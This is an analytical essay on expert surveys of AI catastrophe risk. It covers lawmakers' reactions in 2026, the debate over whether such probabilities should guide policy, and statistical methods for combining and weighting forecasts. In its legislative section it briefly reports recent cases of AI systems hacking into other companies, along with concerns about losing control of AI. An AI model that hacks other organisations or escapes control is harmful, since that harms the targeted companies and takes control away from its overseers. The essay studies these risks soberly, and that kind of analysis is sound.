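People outside the field may also understand the number differently than researchers intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI company a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Some readers suspected that Hubinger's post was marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios doubts that this is the whole story, since prominent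 researchers had given similar estimates for years.

### What lawmakers said and proposed

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of the warnings. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his existing bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, proposed a select committee. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign of treating the issue as urgent. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. An alarming figure can therefore make a legislator less willing to listen.

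These responses came after Hubinger's estimate, but the estimate did not necessarily cause them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most drastic proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development, on 3 September, five days before the posts by Coxon and Hubinger. The announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited recent cases of AI systems hacking into other companies and AI companies' promises to stop if they lost control, but gave no probability of catastrophe.

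Their bill does not depend on a probability either. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story on the bill's launch on 23 September, reports that it would ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. Because the ban is based on what a system can do, a new survey putting the risk at 1% or 20% would not change which systems it covers. According to the story, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

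LaCasse relays a report by the news outlet Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a second bill, a bipartisan one that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. But according to Geo News, Thune had told Reuters in July that his bill would address "catastrophic risks", so the resignation probably sped up work that had already begun. Coxon's warning did not include a percentage.

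Campaigners also relied on events. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for binding safety standards. They based their case on that summer's AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and gave no estimate of the risk. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter interviewed on the public television station TPT, attributed the impact of Coxon's warning to his resignation, the severity of his claims and the recent hacking incidents.

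When lawmakers did use numbers, they took them from individuals. Earlier in 2026, Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of 10–20% in a post, Kashmir Reader reports. Senators also asked experts about that estimate at a session in the spring. One said it was not exaggerated and that the risk could be far above 20% without regulation, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026). An AI system wrote that summary from a video, so its details may be unreliable.

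Sanders then arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* names Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers. Hinton and Tegmark are well known for their concern about AI, and Cotra had helped investigate one of the summer's incidents. They were sensible choices for a briefing on dangers, but senators who took them as representative of expert opinion would probably overestimate how worried most AI researchers are.

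The negotiations over the Thune bill could eventually give consensus figures a formal role. Senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, as in the 8% example. If they did so here, developers and regulators would have a strong interest in which survey and pooling rule a court accepted.

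### A summary without its reasons

Organisers can also leave out important qualifications when they summarise their own surveys. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made this complaint about LEAP's fifth wave. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its summary of 23 February 2026, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting and said that people debated the milestone's significance.

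Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the summary left out the reasons for that debate, though the institute's full report gave them. Many forecasters thought AI had an advantage on questions with plentiful data, such as weather, sport and finance, but did worse on geopolitics. The superforecasters' score also dated from 2024, while new AI systems kept getting chances to beat it. One respondent said that with enough attempts, some system would beat it by luck.

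The complaint is partly fair. The summary gave the right dates and correctly warned that people disagreed about what the dates meant. But an intelligence agency deciding whether to replace human analysts would need to know that many forecasters expected AI to win mainly on other kinds of questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the superforecasters it quotes did not all agree. One said that beating the adjusted score would be much harder than being competitive, and expected the last improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

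The wording about the date was accurate but gave readers too little information to judge what it implied. The institute made a different error with the 23% chance of rapid progress, where it described a different quantity from the one panellists had forecast. It has since corrected that error.

### The argument against using these probabilities in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such figures at all. They start from the principle that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability doesn't count as one unless someone can explain where it came from. They then consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

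To estimate a risk from past cases, as a car insurer does, a forecaster needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Scientists have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

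Forecasters are left to rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, a quarter of AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave answers close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation, with little use of quantitative models.

A good track record could show whose judgement to trust, but they argue that it can't do so for very rare events. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event, and G does too but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but the two differ only on the rarest events. If ε is G's minimum, the difference between their average scores is roughly ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses the square of the error. To detect so small a difference against the ordinary noise in scores, an evaluator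 needs about this many forecasts:

logarithmic rule: 1 / ε⁴ = 100 million

Brier rule: 1 / ε⁶ = 1 trillion

The calculation assumes that the evaluator mixes rare events with ordinary ones. An evaluator who asks only about rare events can detect G's exaggeration much sooner. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance, G expects about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If G's 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5%. So evaluators can detect exaggerated estimates of rare risks if they ask enough questions, but they still can't show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction.

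Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging helps, because forecasters may share biases. They expect these biases to make estimates too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some in the safety community may use a high estimate to signal commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the higher end of a range.

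Part of that last effect is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their range of estimates, while the median might better describe their "true belief". But a government calculating expected loss needs the mean.

Their final premise is that when governments use these numbers, extinction is so great a loss that almost any probability of it seems to justify drastic action. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could justify halting AI development. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help across a wide range of risk levels, including negligible ones. They accept forecasts of more measurable things, such as test results or economic effects, and praise the XPT for publishing its reasoning. But they think policymakers should ignore surveys that give only combined numbers.

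### Replies to the argument

One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, so governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. In the 8% example, a government that refuses the measure because the estimates are unreliable still acts as if the risk were below 8%.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate existential risk from AI, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. This principle is defensible, but it concerns who should bear the consequences of a mistake and gives no evidence about the risk. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering the public would put the burden on the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. This prediction needs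 as much support as the claims they criticise, because it is a judgement about the same risk that they say nobody can estimate.

Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that policymakers have to guess about the future whether or not they use a survey, because whether to rush or regulate a technology depends on how large its benefits and harms will be. Where no trustworthy model exists, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision maker's own unstated guesses.

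Grace does not want governments to act on the exact figures, which she calls rough estimates that should usually prompt urgent, more detailed analysis. Her position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than it first appears, but the two sides still disagree about whether a survey should count for anything. Grace has the better case on that question. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and ESPAI is good evidence that this is false, even if we can learn little from it about how likely extinction is.

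A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, defended probabilities as a way to make disagreements precise, since words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both can also estimate the chance of a warning sign, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the sceptic gave the attack a 1% chance, the worried person gave it 80%, and it then happened, the sceptic should change their mind much more.

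In the manager's example, the sceptic moves to one in a thousand, which is too high. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance in the 1% of cases where the attack happens, its overall chance is at least one in 100,000, not one in a million. To keep the overall estimate at one in a million, the sceptic can go no higher than one in 10,000. This correction supports the manager's broader point, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

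The manager also cites a Metaculus forecast of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined estimate rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still predicting that Russia would not invade. It invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a frequently revised forecast can help governments, but forecasters have had many earlier wars and similar crises to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to forecasts of events with no such history.

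Governments can use consensus figures to learn what researchers believe, identify warning signs and decide where to investigate. The case for using one combined percentage in a cost calculation is much weaker, because the result may depend more on how the estimates were combined than on any evidence about AI.

### Whether a consensus figure has changed a decision

There seems to be no documented case of a consensus figure changing a government's decision on AI. The claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10% risk of extinction reached large audiences, but no law or regulation is known to have depended on it. In September 2026, lawmakers responded mostly to incidents, a resignation and statements by prominent individuals.

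Surveys may still have had an indirect influence by making it more respectable for politicians to discuss extinction, though this would be hard to detect. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members who have made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. An AI model assigned the ratings, and Amram checked most of those for senators but fewer for the House. The count does not show what caused this concern.

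The closest documented parallel is in climate assessment. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Its scientists left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea because they could not yet model it well enough. They said so openly, but someone who quoted only the range would omit this warning. The IPCC's 2001 range had reached 88 centimetres, so a careless reader could conclude that the worst case had improved.

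In *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three co-authors argued that the IPCC's search for consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcomes, and that policymakers also needed to understand extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. In 2008 the Delta Committee, which advised the Dutch government on flood protection, recommended preparing for a sea-level rise of 65 to 130 centimetres by 2100, including the sinking of the land. Planners who had used the IPCC's upper figure of 59 centimetres would have prepared for less than the committee's lowest figure.

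A median can also hide extreme possibilities. The IPCC's scientists left out a process they could not agree on. Reporting only the invented panel's median of 5% leaves out D's 20% and E's 50%, even if nobody decides to exclude them. In the September episode, by contrast, the public heard an estimate from the high end of expert opinion but none from the middle or the low end.

The comparison with climate is weaker when a government wants to know what a policy would achieve. Scientists can project sea level with and without emissions cuts. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that AI has no such clear baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. A forecaster who gives a 5% risk may already be assuming that companies and governments will take many precautions. ESPAI's figure therefore does not show how much a new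 law would reduce the risk, or how much the risk would grow without existing safeguards.

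## Practices that correct a consensus figure

Survey organisers and compilers can remedy many of these defects. Some remedies take a few minutes of each expert's time or an extra sentence in a report. The more ambitious ones need a long record of forecasts with known outcomes, which exists for company earnings and elections but not for AI catastrophe.

### Giving old answers less weight

A compiler who doesn't want to throw old answers away can let their weight shrink with age. A common formula halves the weight after a fixed time, called the half-life:

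weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of six months, a new answer has a weight of 1, a six-month-old answer 0.5 and a year-old answer 0.25. Suppose again that A and B in the invented panel answered a year before the others. The compiler multiplies each estimate by its weight and divides the sum by the total weight:

weighted mean = (0.25 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 5% + 20% + 50%) / 3.5 = 21.5%

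The unweighted mean is 15.2%. The weighted median, the answer at which the running total of weights passes half, rises from 5% to 20%. With a two-year half-life it stays at 5%, so the result depends on the half-life the compiler chooses.

If A and B instead answered again and doubled their odds, the mean would be 15.4% and the median 5%. In that case, dropping the two old answers or applying a six-month half-life to them gives a worse result than counting them in full.

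A fixed half-life also assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate. With a half-life of one year, ESPAI's 2016 answers would have kept only 1/64 of their weight by 2022, even though they were still nearly current. The 2022 answers would have kept 45% of their weight in October 2023, when they were badly out of date.

Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, tested several ways of weighting forecasts by age on 650 Metaculus questions averaging 893 forecasts each. They combined the forecasts made up to an early, a middle and a late point in each question's life, and scored the results against the outcome. The table gives the average Brier score of the median under each weighting. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.250.

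| Weighting | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All forecasts count equally | 0.143 |
| Only the most recent 20% count | 0.143 |
| Weight shrinks steadily with each newer forecast | 0.151 |
| Weight depends on when opinion last changed | 0.137 |

Steadily reducing the weight of older forecasts did worse than ignoring their age. Hassoun and colleagues cut each forecast's weight by a tenth whenever a newer one arrived, so the weight halved after about seven forecasts and the last twenty carried almost nine-tenths of the total. On a question with hundreds of forecasts, this gives most of them almost no weight.

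The most accurate method detects when opinion changed. The researchers sorted forecasts into five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and calculated the probability, at each moment, that the forecasts before and after it came from different distributions. A forecast's weight is the probability that it came after the latest change. When forecasters were asked whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, their activity jumped in August 2017 and their estimates rose. Forecasts made after that got weights of at least 0.8, and earlier ones got less than 0.25.

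The method improved on the plain median by about 4%. It detects when a crowd changed its mind, but on some of the questions the crowd had moved in the wrong direction. It also needs a steady stream of forecasts. Metaculus has one, and already weights its community prediction towards recent forecasts. ESPAI lacks one, and lists of p(doom) have too few entries to detect a change in opinion.

### Asking the panel again

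Asking experts again shows whether their opinions have changed, and repeating a single question would take each of them only a few minutes.

Organisers could repeat survey questions after important events, if they decide in advance which events count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted and researchers at the think tank RAND directed and checked, recommends that governments name observable events that would make them rethink their plans. Its examples are AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Organisers could reopen a question after the same events. If the best models can now complete tasks that take a week, and the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach two-week tasks in about March 2027, at least on METR's well-specified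 tasks. The RAND review also warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.

Repeating an expert survey only after alarming news could bias the series of estimates. Experts surveyed in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation might have given higher estimates than they would have a month earlier or later. Regular surveys, with extra ones after events on a published list, would reduce this bias, especially if the list included reassuring events such as a long period without progress.

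Organisers should also record when an expert confirms an earlier answer. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how researchers studying forecasting tournaments count how often forecasters re-enter their latest forecast. An AI panel could show each expert their previous answer and ask them to change or confirm it. A confirmed answer is current, however long ago the expert first gave it. Seeing the previous answer might discourage experts from revising it, but organisers could test this by hiding it from a random half of the panel.

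### Comparing the same people

The economists Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey about the American economy. They warned that its average can change because forecasters join or leave, and recommended following the same forecasters over time.

When F replaced A in the invented panel, the median rose from 5% to 20%. The median of the other four was 12.5% before and after, so the matched panel, which includes only those four, correctly shows no change. The matched panel is less useful for estimating the level of risk, because it leaves out the opinions of A and F.

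A matched panel shrinks quickly if it includes only people who answered every round. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that among regular forecasters in the same economic survey, 84% of those who answered in one quarter also answered in the next. At that rate, only about half would answer all of the next four surveys. Among occasional forecasters, only 3% of those who missed one quarter answered in the next.

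Capistrán and Timmermann also checked whether poor forecasters were more likely to leave the survey. Long-serving participants were less likely to drop out, but the link between leaving and past accuracy was very weak. Economists who stay are therefore probably about as accurate as those who leave. This is reassuring for matched comparisons, but it doesn't show that the two groups hold the same opinions. In a survey on AI risk, people who have become less worried might lose interest and drop out.

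An organiser can show how much dropouts could change the result. Suppose 100 experts answer the first round and 60 return, of whom 24 put the risk at 10% or more. Depending on what the other 40 now think, the share of the original 100 who put the risk that high could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. AI Impacts could invite its earlier ESPAI respondents back alongside each new sample, but it would have to store their names with their answers, which would make it harder to promise anonymity.

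### Setting and publishing the rules in advance

A compiler who decides which answers to count after seeing them can often choose the result. The invented panel's mean is 15.2% with everyone included, 8.7% without the highest and lowest answers, and 6.5% without E. All three choices are defensible, but only the last gives a mean below 8%, the level at which the government in the earlier example would act.

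Publishing the rules before the survey opens prevents the organiser from choosing them after seeing the answers. The rules should state whom the organiser will invite, how long an answer remains valid, when the organiser will exclude a completed survey, and how the compiler will treat answers of exactly 0%. Those answers matter most if the compiler uses the geometric mean of odds.

Fixed rules make a consensus figure less accurate when the compiler has useful inside information, as I/B/E/S had about company earnings. Organisers of AI surveys have no such information about catastrophe, so they would lose little accuracy by following fixed rules.

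Outsiders also need an archive of individual answers to check whether the organiser followed the rules. Adamczewski needed the anonymised answers that AI Impacts had published to show how much ESPAI's date depended on combining two questions. The archive must stay fixed, unlike the I/B/E/S records that changed between downloads. An organiser can number and date each version and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone alters an answer, the code will almost certainly change.

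The main drawback of publishing individual answers is the loss of privacy. Anonymous answers from 2,778 researchers reveal little about any one of them, but a reader might recognise some of the 59 attendees in the summit survey from their jobs and opinions. An organiser of a small survey can publish the answers to each question as a separate list, without personal details. Readers could then recompute the mean and median, but could not compare one person's answers to different questions.

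### Following up people who did not reply

An organiser can estimate non-response bias by choosing some non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them, with a larger payment and only one question. If a share *r* of the people contacted replied at first, the estimate for everyone contacted is:

overall share = *r* × share among first respondents + (1 − *r*) × share among non-respondents

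In ESPAI's 2023 round, 15% of those invited replied, and 58% of those who answered the risk question gave at least 5%. Suppose AI Impacts had followed up with 500 of the people who had not replied, 300 had answered, and 45% of those had given at least 5%. The estimated share of all invitees giving at least 5% would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 45%, or 47%, and the median would fall below 5%. The 300 late answers would affect the result far more than the thousands of early ones, because they would represent the 85% who did not reply at first.

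Because 200 people still wouldn't have replied, the overall share answering 5% or more could be anywhere from 32%, if all of them would have answered below 5%, to 66%, if none would have. Without any follow-up, the possible range is 9% to 94%. The extra answers would cost $30,000 at $100 each, compared with about $139,000 for paying all the original respondents $50 each. This method doesn't require knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so it works as well for AI risk as for any other survey topic.

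### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The practices so far weight experts equally unless their answers are old. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. The organiser asks each expert about quantities whose true values the organiser knows or will soon know. For each quantity, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low.

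The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true values in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. If *s* is the share of true values that actually falls in a range and *p* is the expected share, the mismatch over *N* questions is:

mismatch = 2*N* × the sum over the four ranges of *s* × ln(*s* / *p*)

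The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. (Statisticians calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) The table gives the scores of three imaginary experts after 20 questions.

| Expert | Lowest range | Second | Third | Highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
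| Y | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Z is overconfident, since eight of the 20 true values fell outside ranges that should have contained all but two. An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a set level get no weight. Z's narrow ranges would get a higher information score than Y's, but probably not high enough to make up for a calibration score a hundred times lower.

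Cooke and his colleagues have tested the weighting method by calculating experts' weights from some of the questions and checking the combined forecast on the rest. The weighted combination has usually beaten the plain average. The organiser must write perhaps ten or twenty good questions close to the subject, and each expert must spend time answering them.

An organiser could score forecasters on questions about AI progress that will soon be resolved, such as METR's next results or the revenue of AI companies. Those scores would be a reasonable basis for weighting their forecasts of similar quantities. To use the scores to weight estimates of extinction risk, the organiser would have to assume that people who are well calibrated about next year's test results are also better judges of an event that has never happened.

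### What forecasting tournaments found about weighting

The best evidence on weighting comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, asked thousands of volunteers to forecast world events and called the top 2% each season superforecasters.

In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) analysed 136 questions from the last season. Their algorithm for combining forecasts gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. The most accurate ordinary forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one. The combined forecast of 139 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.156, compared with 0.203 for 430 ordinary forecasters, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better.

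The choice of forecasters mattered more than the algorithm. A simple average of the superforecasters' latest answers had a 15% lower error score than the full algorithm applied to ordinary forecasters' answers. Within each group, the algorithm was only slightly more accurate than the simple average.

Other tournament results favour weighting. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that prices in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, were more accurate than the simple mean of forecasters' answers. Teams of forecasters beat the market once researchers weighted each answer by its age and the forecaster's past performance, then recalibrated the result. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* tests a method that scores people by how much they improve the group's forecast and counts only those who improve it. The method beat the unweighted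 average in a test with 1,233 forecasters and almost 200 events.

Correcting a consensus figure can bring only small gains. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast, which it said gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a Brier score of 0.122 for this second forecast, compared with 0.127 for the community prediction.

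Economists have had more trouble beating simple averages. Capistrán and Timmermann tried a range of methods on forecasts of 14 economic variables since 1981, and most did worse than the equal-weighted average. Methods that estimate the best weights by regression need long, overlapping records, and participants come and go too often to provide them. Only two approaches did better on average. One gives more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors. The other keeps equal weights and corrects the average for its past bias:

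corrected forecast = *α* + *β* × average forecast

The researchers estimate *α* and *β* by comparing past average forecasts with what happened. Using this correction only where the data supported it improved the forecasts for nearly half of the variables. Nobody can estimate *α* or *β* for extinction, because there are no past outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

These findings fit together if weighting works only when the organiser has plenty of scored forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise well-resourced organisers to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Even 100 questions may be too few, because *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which that many aren't enough to reveal who is more accurate in the long run. The superforecasters stayed accurate for two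 further years over hundreds of questions, which is good evidence that their success was more than luck, but AI risk panels have no comparable record.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe ways to score forecasters before anyone knows the outcome, such as measuring how far each answer is from the group's combined one. In the invented panel, D would score best against the mean, since D's 20% is closest to it, and C would score best against the median, which is C's own 5%. E would score worst against both. That is fair if E is mistaken, but if E has noticed something the others missed, using these scores as weights would reduce the influence of the best-informed member.

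### Pushing averages towards 0% or 100%

Forecasters often find that an average of several people's probabilities is too cautious, and make it more extreme. The Good Judgment Project used this formula, where *p* is the average and *a* sets the strength of the correction:

adjusted probability = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

Extremizing a consensus probability raises its odds to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, the probability stays the same, and if *a* is more than 1, it moves away from 50%. If two experts each move from 50% to 20% after reading different studies, an *a* of 2 gives the correct combined estimate of 5.9%. If they read the same study, *a* should be 1. The right value of *a* therefore depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

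Atanasov and colleagues used earlier seasons to estimate the extremizing parameter *a* at 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tentatively recommends extremizing, based on a theoretical result that doesn't clearly apply to real forecasts, though the adjustment did well on Metaculus data.

In the invented panel, an *a* of 1.5 lowers the mean from 15.2% to 7.1%, and an *a* of 1.32 lowers it to 9.4%. A government that adopts its measure only when the estimate is above 8% would reject it in the first case and adopt it in the second. The stronger correction would lower ESPAI's 5% to 1.2%.

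This adjustment has little justification for AI risk. The Good Judgment Project fitted its values to questions about world events that were open for a median of 82 days, and could check them against outcomes. AI experts also share much of their evidence, which is a reason to keep *a* close to 1. Because the formula lowers every probability under 50%, applying it without good reason would make most estimates of catastrophe look more reassuring than the experts intended.

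### How the XPT's short-term forecasts turned out

The XPT allows a direct check of whether accuracy on short-term questions goes with any particular view of extinction. In 2025 the organisers scored participants on the 38 questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

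| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results are closer to one test than to four, because AI improved faster than expected in all four cases. One test would favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns, as if the results were independent, would overstate the evidence at about 65 to 1.

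Experts did not have the same advantage over superforecasters outside AI. They overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts had also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be correct for AI.

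Across all 38 questions, the gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which is good evidence for combining answers even without weights. But it didn't beat a simple extension of past trends, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities.

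The institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried. With only 38 questions, luck affects the accuracy scores a good deal, which could hide a real relationship. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such risks is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for them are hard to find.

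A compiler who wanted to weight the XPT's extinction estimates would therefore have to choose between track records that point in different directions:

| Record used for weighting | Who gains weight | Likely effect on the extinction estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI results | AI experts | Up, towards their median of 3% |
| All 38 questions | Neither group | Little change |
| Predicting other participants' forecasts | People with lower estimates | Down |

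None of these records shows who is right about extinction. Giving some forecasters much more weight would also make the average depend on very few people. If one of the 29 AI experts had 16 times the weight of each of the others, that person would have 36% of the total weight. Until there is better evidence, the most defensible choice is to weight everyone in a group equally and publish separate figures for groups that disagree, as the XPT's organisers did.

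More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but even these may reveal little about which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. AI experts gave 9%, though Hadshar reports that only five of them answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

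### What to report with a figure

Anyone who quotes a consensus figure can report how it was made. The most important details are the survey date, who was asked, the response rate, the exact question, the method used to combine the answers, the spread of answers and any condition that respondents had to assume.

Even careful writers can mislead readers about the pooling rule. The RAND review calls 2047 the survey's "median" date for HLMI, which sounds like the middle researcher's answer, but the date comes from an average of the respondents' curves. The review also notes that a forecast without conditions gives a government little information about the effects of its own choices, and recommends asking experts for forecasts under different policies. The condition in ESPAI's risk question concerns technology, not policy.

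Applied to ESPAI's 5%, the specification gives:

| Detail | ESPAI's 5% |
|---|---|
| Field date | 5–24 October 2023 |
| Who was asked | Researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues; 2,704 answered this question |
| Response rate | 15% of those contacted |
| Exact question | Divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"; no deadline |
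| Pooling rule | Median (the mean is 9%) |
| Spread | 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, and 38% gave 10% or more |
| Condition | HLMI will exist at some point |

A journalist or legislator with room for only two sentences can still report the survey date, the response rate and the spread of answers along with the median: "In October 2023, AI researchers gave a median 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines come to outperform people at every task. About 15% of those contacted replied, and 38% of those who answered put the chance at 10% or more."
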